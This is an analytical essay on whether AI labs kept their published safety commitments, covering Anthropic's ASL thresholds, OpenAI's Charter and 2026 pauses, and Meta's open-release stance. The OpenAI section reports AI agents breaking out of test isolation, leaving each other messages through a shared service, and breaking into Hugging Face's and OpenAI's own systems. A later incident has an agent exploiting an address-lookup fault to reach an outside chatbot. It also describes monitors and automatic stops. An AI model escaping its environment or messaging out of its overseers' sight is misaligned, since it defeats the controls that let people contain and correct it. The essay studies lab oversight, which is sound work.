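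Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards. This suggests the test results affected the decision, since a company that only wanted to look careful could have announced stricter safeguards for both models.

The new safeguards included classifiers, separate AI models that screen users' questions and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold covered more than that. Anthropic also paid outsiders to report ways around the classifiers. To protect the model's weights, it introduced more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems, because a thief would need to copy a very large file.

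It is less clear that the rule caused the response. Soon after launching Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to give its next most advanced model stronger protections, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start finding their faults. So Anthropic might well have added the protections even if the tests on Claude Opus 4 had been reassuring.

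Anthropic's announcement *Activating ASL-3 protections* calls the decision proactive and says that the policy "allows" the company to err on the side of caution. But it also explains that the policy requires stricter safeguards whenever Anthropic has not determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold, and Anthropic had not determined this. The company therefore presented a requirement of its own policy as a choice. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, *TIME* reported that the model had triggered the safeguards after evaluators found it might help novices build biological weapons. Under the policy, however, the safeguards were triggered because nobody could show that the model wouldn't help them do so.

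By preparing early, Anthropic also avoided the hardest part of its promise. If the ASL-3 safeguards had not been ready, the policy would have required interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. Without those, Anthropic would have had to withdraw the model or delete its weights, and it could not have continued training comparable models until its security was good enough. None of this happened, so it is unknown whether Anthropic would have accepted a long delay. The company also judged its own compliance, and it had slightly narrowed the security standard eight days earlier.

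Anthropic had also stated publicly that it might remove the protections if it concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold after all. In February 2026 it reported that the evidence was still ambiguous, even after an extensive laboratory trial, and that it was still improving the safeguards. Anthropic could have used that ambiguity as an excuse to remove the safeguards, so leaving them in place counts modestly in its favor.

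### Why the cost of a kept promise matters

An unreliable lab is more likely to break a promise that requires a large sacrifice, so outsiders learn more when a lab keeps that kind of promise than when it keeps an easy one.

Suppose an observer thinks a lab is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable. A reliable lab keeps any condition with probability 0.9. An unreliable lab keeps a condition with probability 0.8 if it requires little sacrifice, 0.5 if it requires a moderate sacrifice and 0.2 if it requires a large one. The observer therefore expects the lab to keep a condition requiring a large sacrifice with probability 0.55, the average of 0.9 and 0.2. These figures are again invented.

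| Condition the lab has kept | Probability that it is reliable | Probability that it will keep a very costly condition |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| Moderately costly | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Very costly | 0.82 | 0.77 |

The ASL-3 safeguards probably belong in the middle row. They used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, and Anthropic expected in its policy that the security standard would occupy roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. But the safeguards did not visibly delay a product, and Anthropic later described their costs to the company as reasonable.

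The calculation generously assumes that a reliable lab stays reliable however much it stands to lose. A company may sincerely accept a moderate loss for safety and still refuse one that would put it out of business. Nine months after activating ASL-3, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, which could have hurt its business far more than ASL-3. This should not have astonished an observer who had raised their estimate to 0.65, though it would have disappointed them.

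### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. OpenAI would work out the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

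The condition in OpenAI's Charter includes a probability and a deadline, but the Charter doesn't say who decides whether it has been met. By default, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was close to AGI, ahead of OpenAI, and careful, with good values. Few companies think all of this about a competitor, and a company with investors has strong reasons not to say so. The competitor would also have to want OpenAI's help.

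Forecasts have already come near the suggested trigger. In March 2025 Anthropic, which describes itself as focused on safety, told the White House that it expected powerful AI to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, which was within two years. By powerful AI it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Its announcement in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research also suggests that such systems are close. Neither statement gives a probability that Anthropic itself will build AGI as the Charter defines it, and a company's forecast about its own field is not independent evidence. Still, the two statements gave OpenAI grounds to discuss the clause if it wanted to apply it.

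A forecast about one company isn't enough, because the promise applies only if the other project would build AGI before OpenAI. Suppose independent forecasters gave Anthropic and OpenAI each a 60 percent chance of building AGI within two years. Anthropic would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably reply that it was just as close. If Anthropic had adopted the same clause, each company would have grounds to stop competing and help the other. The clause works best when one careful project is far ahead. It gives the least guidance in a close race, which is what OpenAI was worried about.

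It is also uncertain whether the promise still stands. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. However, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a new set of principles published by the company's chief executive in April 2026, does not include the promise or mention the Charter. index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that the idea of stepping aside is gone. The nearest replacement is an expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI would then cooperate with rivals as one of several leading companies, not give up its own project.

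Altman also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's operating principles change. If the April principles replaced the promise to assist a rival, he broke this pledge in the same document where he made it, since he gave no reason there for dropping the older promise. If they did not replace it, OpenAI has two statements of principle that differ on rivals. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* reads the principle of adaptability as reserving the right to change course, which would make it a very broad right to amend the principles.

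OpenAI's corporate restructuring adds to the doubt. The *November update* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign about the restructuring, compares several possible arrangements and lists the promise to stop competing as surviving under some and lapsing by default under others. The value of a promise this large depends a lot on who could enforce it, and it is hard to name anyone outside the company who could.

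### OpenAI's turn to secrecy

OpenAI also predicted in the Charter that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future", although it was publishing most of its research in 2018. It expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

OpenAI first acted on this in February 2019, when it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive text. The announcement quoted the sentence from the Charter. OpenAI then released progressively larger versions and published the full model that November. Altman now calls the worry misplaced, but says the company learned from it to release models gradually. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, reports that Miles Brundage, who used to lead the company's policy work,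 disputed the fairness of OpenAI's later account of the launch.

The more important change came in March 2023 with GPT-4, a far more capable model. OpenAI's technical report left out the model's size and design, the computing power used, and how OpenAI had built the training data. It cited competition and the safety implications of such models as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told *The Verge* that safety was not yet as important a reason as competition, though he expected that to change. He also said the company's earlier policy of openness had been wrong.

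The Charter gives only one of these reasons, safety and security, and doesn't mention protecting a lead over competitors. Although it correctly predicted that OpenAI would publish less, Sutskever's remark takes away much of the credit for foresight, because safety was the weaker of the two reasons. He deserves some credit for candor, though, since anyone mainly concerned with making the decision look principled would have put safety first.

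The other half of the prediction was more accurate. OpenAI withheld technical details about GPT-4 but shared safety research, publishing a long account of the model's risks that included what testers had gotten early versions to produce.

In January 2016, a month after OpenAI's public launch, Sutskever emailed co-founder Elon Musk that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published the email in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company.

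The email is good evidence that the idea of secrecy predated 2023. But it can't serve as a condition stated in advance, because outsiders did not see it for eight years. It also suggests that OpenAI's openness was partly self-interested. If OpenAI shared its work to attract researchers, it had less reason to keep sharing once it was famous, and it did not mention that in its public statements in 2018.

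### Meta's condition for open release

Meta became important in AI largely by publishing the weights of its Llama models. In April 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta would stop doing so if there were some qualitative change in what the models could do and Meta felt that publishing them would be irresponsible. He also said that he had not committed to releasing everything the company made.

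A year later Meta published the weights of two Llama 4 models. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote in a public letter that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open. He told investors the same day that some models were too large for most outsiders to use, and wondered whether publishing them would mainly help competitors. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new superintelligence laboratory, without publishing the weights. It said it hoped to open later versions.

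It is hard to tell whether the 2024 condition was met. It required a qualitative change, which could describe almost any good new model, and a feeling at Meta that publishing would be irresponsible, which only Meta could report. Danger is a less likely explanation for keeping Muse Spark closed because Meta hopes to open later versions. Those will presumably be more capable, so if Muse Spark were too dangerous to publish, they would be worse, unless Meta expected to find better safeguards in the meantime.

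The commercial explanation is simpler. Meta had spent heavily to catch up with its competitors and had less reason to share the result with them. Zuckerberg had raised this possibility himself in July 2025, well before Muse Spark. But when a company names both a safety reason and a business reason in advance, without saying which would be enough, readers can anticipate the decision but learn very little about its motive.

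### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI's pauses differ from its secrecy and from Meta's closed model because the company became stricter, somewhat to its own disadvantage. The pauses followed an incident in July 2026, when models escaped their isolated environment while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. An internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible, according to the Japanese news report 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). AI agents that were supposed to be separate left one another messages in a service that supplied software components, and reached the internet through the same service. They broke into part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

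The second event concerned Astra, a different model that OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a broader slowdown. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold. Altman wrote on X that "we always said we would take action" if the models' capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety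 standoff* (2026). Much of this claim about conditions stated in advance can be checked against the framework OpenAI published in April 2025.

| Event in 2026 | Closest published condition | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July: models escape and break into Hugging Face | If safeguards seem not to be working, check the evidence and review them | Paused research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
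| 7 August: OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is Critical | Add safeguards during development for models forecast to reach Critical | Paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 1 September: OpenAI designates Astra as Critical | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Released Astra two days later with stronger protections |
| 20 September: an agent in training reaches an outside chatbot | Pause the activity unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | Stopped the job after about two and a half hours, then paused its most capable models' training until 1 October |

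Altman's claim holds up best for Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported, roughly correctly, that OpenAI's framework required the company to slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place. The framework calls for extra safeguards during the development of any model that has reached the Critical level or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it. Unlike Anthropic's policy, it does not treat a model as having a capability when the company cannot rule that capability out, but in August OpenAI acted almost as if that rule applied.

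The framework's strongest clause required a halt, but OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra. It continued some training and testing that already met the new security rules and held back a large amount of other work. OpenAI could defend this by pointing out that it had not yet formally found Astra to be Critical, and that it had announced a list of stricter controls on 7 August, which might count as specifying the safeguards the clause requires. Both defenses are plausible, but together they mean that the clause could apply to a model without ever completely stopping its development.

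The Hugging Face escape fits the published conditions less well. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, one level below Critical. Under its framework, that rating calls for security controls during development and safeguards before release. If OpenAI would have given the research model the same rating, the framework didn't require it to pause. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards aren't working as expected, the framework commits it only to checking the evidence and reviewing the safeguards.

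Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied simply reacting to the breach and described a general tightening as its models grew more capable. But the company's announcement lists the breach first of the two developments behind the slowdown. OpenAI also says there that it needs an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", which is close to admitting that the framework had not provided for what happened. So the restrictions on Astra followed a published condition. The two-week pause went further than any condition required, so OpenAI would be overstating its earlier commitments if it claimed it had always said it would pause.

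September's pause is a better test in one respect, because by then OpenAI had published a more exact condition for pausing. OpenAI announced in August that its new monitoring system would alert the safety, security and research teams if it identified a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams could not conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

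On 20 September, an agent on a training task that involved searching for information found a fault in how its environment looked up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a chatbot outside OpenAI. According to OpenAI's report, as cited by 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and the job stopped after about two and a half hours.

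The alert was therefore prompt, but staff were slow to stop the job. If the system treated this as a likely violation of a critical boundary, which unauthorized internet access surely is, they should have paused the job about two hours sooner. The rule covered only the activity that had raised the alarm, but OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models for eleven days while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. Nobody could have predicted this wider pause from the rule's text. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* connected the same pause with agents' unexpected behavior on government websites, so the fault in the address system may not have been the only concern.

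OpenAI's failure to state conditions in advance counts less against it than it would if the company had loosened a safeguard, because few companies want to stop training their best models. OpenAI reported great cost and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power used by the monitored work. Accepting these burdens is better evidence of sincerity than a vague sentence from 2023 would have been.

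There are also self-interested explanations. In Axios' August report, Andrew Freedman of the safety nonprofit Fathom called the effort legitimate but also said that more researchers would have left OpenAI without a pause. Several senior safety staff had already gone. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another breach could have been very expensive. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) points out that by 11 September demand for Astra had left OpenAI so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training can free some computing power for customers, which could have made the September pause easier for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this was the reason for it, though, and the shortage came too late to explain OpenAI's actions in August.

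Anthropic had similar evidence that month and did not pause. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, though staff had accidentally given them an internet connection. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it did not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Either company could have been right about its own models, but an outsider could not have predicted from the two published policies that OpenAI would be the one to pause.

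OpenAI has since begun to publish conditions that might have covered these events. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September during the second pause, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It was still working on a framework to turn this into rules. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the arrangements that followed. According to 日本時事新聞, frontier training now runs without an internet connection, and if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. A separate control can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

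An automatic stop is an unusually strong condition because nobody has to decide under pressure whether to honor it. It applies to only one job, though, and people still decide whether to pause everything else and what to tell the public. Any OpenAI employee can propose disclosing an incident, but if colleagues disagree, the company's own Safety Advisory Group decides, so outsiders may not hear when the condition is met.

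## Thresholds rewritten as models approach them

A lab can keep a condition in its policy and still weaken it by changing what counts as meeting it. Suppose a lab has promised extra safeguards once a model passes half of a set of tests, and then switches to harder tests when scores reach 45 percent. It hasn't broken its promise, and anyone who reads only the new policy will find a condition that no model has met.

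Honest corrections to a threshold also tend to come as models approach it, because that is when its faults usually show. Nobody studies borderline cases closely before there are any. Anthropic has changed a threshold, or the tests or safeguards that go with one, in seven of its eight revisions. Its changelog usually gives a reason, so readers can judge each change separately.

### From fixed tests to judgment

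Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, would have required ASL-3 safeguards for a model with some of the skills needed for autonomous replication, which means copying itself onto other computers and continuing to run there without human help. The threshold was passing at least half of a set of tasks, but Anthropic could avoid this requirement by deciding afterward that a test had been too conservative.

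Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint" in October 2024. If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would not have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had picked these abilities to have some threshold while it learned more about the threats. It no longer thought the abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 2.0 also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development.

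Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance. Instead, staff would have to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic argued that fixed tests can miss new dangers or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

Critics complained that the new rule replaced a test score with the judgment of a chief executive who had strong commercial reasons to release the model. Defenders replied that the first policy had not fully specified any test either. They had a point, since Anthropic had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without amending the policy. The new rule was also stricter in one respect, because staff now had to show that a model was safely below the threshold. Anthropic could not show this for Claude Opus 4, so it activated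 its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

Two other changes in version 2.0 look worse because they relaxed requirements Anthropic had just failed to meet. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and the new policy extended the deadline to six months. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in scale between the tested model and the threshold, and the new policy dropped that margin. There are decent arguments for both changes, since rushing makes tests worse and nobody knew how to measure the margin reliably. But a company looking for excuses would also have made these changes. In Anthropic's favor, it disclosed both lapses itself, in a list of several from the policy's first year, when it announced the new version.

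In version 2.1, of 31 March 2025, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. The promise would have required it to define ASL-4 tests once it had an ASL-3 model, and it launched its first model with ASL-3 safeguards 52 days after the change. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat groups, so tying tests to levels added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

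Defenders of this change could point out that the policy already named abilities that would call for more than ASL-3, including a new threshold for help to state weapons programs. Readers can learn from a threshold what a company is worried about, but they also need to see the test to know which result would make the company act.

Version 2.2, of 14 May 2025, changed a safeguard but not the thresholds. The ASL-3 security standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it covered. Anthropic now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, so it no longer had to be able to stop a skilled employee from stealing a model's weights. It reasoned that few employees could steal the weights, and that the weapons threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through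 a universal jailbreak (a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft.

Eight days later Anthropic activated the standard. Holden Karnofsky has since said that staff had disagreed about what it required. Some believed it required protection against skilled engineers with authorized access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. So the amendment may have settled a real confusion, and people do read a standard more closely when they are about to certify that they meet it. But it adopted the reading that the company could meet, only about a week before activation, and the argument for it would have been just as good the previous October.

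### The threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic has rewritten its threshold for AI that does AI research more than any other. The worry is that models that speed up their own development could gain dangerous abilities faster than anyone can test for them.

| Version | What would meet the threshold | Anthropic's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating entry-level research, or dramatically accelerating AI progress | Such abilities could bring rapid, unpredictable advances |
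| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two abilities, as separate thresholds called AI R&D-4 and AI R&D-5 | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 safeguards |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one | Part of the general rewrite |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Doubling the rate of progress in overall capabilities, not researchers' productivity | Readers had found the wording unclear |
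| 3.4, July 2026 | Doubling the rate relative to both the expected rate and the fastest past rate without much AI help, or replacing all of Anthropic's researchers | To exclude cases in which progress is steady or slowing |

Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold referred to a model that could do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company, according to GovAI. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold. It added that confidently ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

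If Opus 4.6 had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, Anthropic would have had to write an affirmative case identifying the most pressing risks from models with goals of their own and explaining how it had reduced them. On the same day, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. It therefore did much of the work that AI R&D-4 required without declaring that a model had reached that threshold.

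Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4, the lower of the two thresholds, along with the commitment to pause. Anthropic was by then finding it hard to say that its models were still below AI R&D-4. The remaining threshold used wording that had previously explained AI R&D-5. GovAI points out that Anthropic no longer commits to writing the affirmative case. Anthropic does recommend that the whole industry make a "strong argument" for safety at this threshold, and its new Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis.

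Anthropic's first Risk Report argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's outside review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In May, METR (2026) published an updated review based on changes it expected Anthropic to make to the report.

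Version 3.1 came five weeks after version 3.0. Readers had noticed that compressing two years of progress into one could mean doubling the overall rate of progress or merely doubling researchers' productivity, and Anthropic chose the overall rate. On its website, Anthropic said the change did not significantly affect the substance, but in the policy's changelog it acknowledged "some substantive changes" to bring the wording closer to what it had intended.

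The choice matters a great deal because productivity doubles much sooner than progress does. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold a year, so doubling the rate means a combined gain of 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of improvement in one. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) adds that finding better algorithms requires both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are about equally important, labor has to speed up by roughly the square of the speedup in algorithmic progress, so algorithms improving two to three times as fast would require labor to speed up by a factor of four to nine.

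Cotra raises the figure to perhaps ten, because easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October 2026. If the threshold had meant doubling productivity, the company would have passed it well before then. The reading Anthropic chose is still more natural, since the original phrase was about "AI progress" and did not mention researchers.

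Version 3.4 addressed the case where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose good ideas are running out, so that progress would fall to half its former pace without AI, but AI keeps it where it was. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and here one might expect the existing trend to continue. That aim is reasonable, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress, and outsiders might well want safeguards at that point too.

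The exclusion may not have made much difference so far. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that most of METR's team thought Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast in October 2026 as they had before October 2025, and that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase. On those figures, the models would have improved 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times (2 / 1.2) as fast as it would otherwise have been. Progress was closer to double its past rate than to double the rate without AI help, the opposite of the case Anthropic excluded. These are rough estimates, and METR's team would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

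The revisions did not keep the threshold out of reach for long. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed it by 15 July. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards the view that they had not. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from the public version that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

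A company that wanted to keep moving the threshold forever would not have made that announcement. But making it in November had far lighter consequences than it would have had a year earlier. Version 3.4 requires a company that reaches the threshold to do ambitious security research, keep comprehensive logs of its AI development, test its models' behavior systematically and produce a Risk Report reviewed by an outsider, but it does not require a halt.

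### The threshold for new biological weapons

Version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help an attacker, such as a moderately resourced team with expert backing, to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. Under version 3.3, a model crosses the threshold if it can replace scarce human expertise, so that a well-funded team could design and deploy such a weapon from start to finish without the specialist it would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred world leaders in the field.

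The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might let a competent team work five times as fast, or help it avoid most of its failed experiments, without replacing any leading specialist, and it is unclear whether that would meet the new threshold. The threshold is easier to reach in another respect, because the weapon now needs to be only about as destructive as COVID-19. Anthropic also compares its models with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise as models improve.

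The changelog's only stated reason is that the new wording better tracks the threat of concern. That reason would fit almost any change to the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does list the revision near the front, along with the one to the AI research threshold, so the company did not hide the revision.

### Tests that stop giving answers

Several of these changes stem from a measurement problem. The usual tests for dangerous abilities are evidence of low risk only while models fail them. Once models start passing, the tests can't be used to tell whether risk is low or high.

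Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability, and that a model with the ability would pass a test 98 percent of the time. If models without it pass only 10 percent of the time, a fail lowers the chance to 0.25 percent and a pass raises it to 52 percent. If, a few generations later, 90 percent of models without the ability also pass, a pass becomes by far the most likely result but raises the chance only from 10 percent to 11 percent.

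Harder tests help for a while, but by August 2026 Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated. Models scored too near the top for the tests to separate them, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The company could still measure how fast its models were improving on a broad index of benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Brinsa reports, the index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic's threshold is 2, so the true rate could be well below or well above it.

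Such figures also come late, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, researchers have already done the work that produced it. Zinner found that Anthropic warned in the 26 October 2026 version of its prospectus that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and added in the 2 November version that this had already happened. Letting the threshold be met by expectation as well as observation is a sensible response, though it substitutes a forecast that outsiders can't check for a figure that they could, in principle.

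When evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends mostly on the policy's default. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show otherwise. Under version 3.4, it will consider the AI research threshold met "if we determine" that one of the two descriptions applies. This may be the most important change of wording in the series, because a company that can't tell whether its models are dangerous no longer has to act. Anthropic softened the change by requiring only that it be "plausible" that automation explains much of the doubling, but it still has to observe or expect the doubling.

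### Pressure on the people who judge

If Anthropic had found that a model had crossed AI R&D-5, or the threshold for helping state weapons programs, its old policy would have called for security strong enough to resist state-backed thieves. According to Karnofsky, the company's leaders thought it reasonably likely that such models would arrive within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that security in time except by pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it almost as much.

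A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have done enormous damage to Anthropic. Karnofsky also thought it would do the public little good, since competitors would carry on. He felt heavy pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to remove the pressure before it led to any.

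This is useful testimony, because companies seldom volunteer that their own risk assessments were under strain. It is also part of the case for a change that Karnofsky led, so it partly serves his interest. The mechanism is plausible either way, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. If an estimate could honestly fall anywhere from 1.5 to 2.5 and the threshold is 2, a slight preference for one method over another can determine whether the estimate crosses it.

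Anthropic tried to fix this by reducing the consequences of a finding. If the threat of a pause had been distorting its judgments, its reports should have become more candid once the threat was gone, but the record since February is mixed. In August the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. The private version of the report, as quoted by Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but also said it "seems plausible we do exceed this factor". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. Evidently a company can have reasons to understate its progress even when no pause depends on it.

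The November announcement fits Karnofsky's prediction better. But Anthropic made the announcement in a prospectus, and companies can be sued for misleading investors there, so Anthropic's lawyers may have had as much to do with the candor as the new policy did.

A different remedy would be to let someone outside the company judge, so that the pressure falls on people who don't depend on the answer. From August to October 2026, Anthropic went some way toward this by giving METR internal data and interviews with researchers. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers go faster. METR could publish its conclusions, but readers had to take much of the reasoning on trust. Lowering the stakes would also make an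 honest finding less useful, because less would follow from it.

### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Within six months, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all gave less weight to autonomous replication, the danger Anthropic had put first in 2023. Anthropic turned it into a checkpoint in October 2024, Google DeepMind dropped its threshold for it in February 2025, and OpenAI moved it in April 2025 to a list of research topics that did not require particular safeguards. The dates are consistent with researchers at all three companies sincerely reaching the same view, but also with the others finding it easier to relax the rule once one company had done so.

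OpenAI's April 2025 revision also changed its biological threshold. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, a model counted as High if it enabled an expert to develop a novel threat or someone with basic training to create a known one. The 2025 version kept only the second criterion at High. It moved the expert criterion to Critical and limited it to highly dangerous novel threats.

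OpenAI also removed persuasion from the abilities it tracked, and said it would address it through its usage rules and its instructions for how models should behave. Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, adding a threshold for harmful manipulation. Because the two companies made opposite choices while looking at similar models, the state of the science can't have determined either choice.

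OpenAI handled its thresholds best in 2026, when it had to decide whether Astra was at the Critical level. It was already rewriting its framework and could have raised the threshold first. Instead it designated Astra as Critical, apparently under the existing definition. It did not change the definition while measuring a model against it, though it gave up little, since it still released Astra within days.

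### Telling a clarification from a retreat

Mowshowitz now takes safety policies seriously but not literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the lab to change the threshold or find a way to ignore the crossing. If a model technically falls short but is obviously risky, he expects the lab to treat it as having crossed. He accepts some loosening, because a lab that could never relax a rule would never dare to write a strict one. But he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a decision is pending, and he wants labs to make some real sacrifices even for rules they have come to think are foolish.

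To apply a higher bar, outsiders need to sort the changes, and one useful way is to check whether the lab's existing models, or its next one or two, would have triggered the old wording. If not, the change didn't relieve the lab of any obligation at the time. This is hard for outsiders to check unless the lab publishes enough results to test both wordings.

It also helps to look at the direction of a whole series of changes, because any single one may have a good excuse. Among Anthropic's revisions to conditions it already had, six made the condition weaker or harder to meet:

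- turning the replication threshold into a checkpoint
- dropping the promise to define the next level's tests
- excluding more insiders from the security standard
- removing AI R&D-4
- choosing the overall rate of progress over productivity
- excluding steady or slowing progress

The revision tightened the biological threshold in some respects and loosened it in others. If honest corrections were equally likely to tighten or loosen a threshold, the probability of six in a row in a specified direction would be 1 in 64.

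That assumption is unfair to Anthropic. It wrote its first thresholds cautiously and with incomplete knowledge, so learning more should have loosened them more often than not. If each honest correction has an 80 percent chance of loosening a threshold, the probability of six in a row is 0.8^6, or about 26 percent, which is not very surprising. Anthropic has also tightened its policy by adding thresholds, including those for AI research, help to state weapons programs and, in version 3.0, sabotage by AI systems. The pattern is a mild reason for suspicion.

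The remaining check is whether the lab identified the flaw before the rule began to constrain it. A company that explains why a threshold is badly designed when no launch depends on it has less to gain than one that discovers the problem two weeks before a launch.

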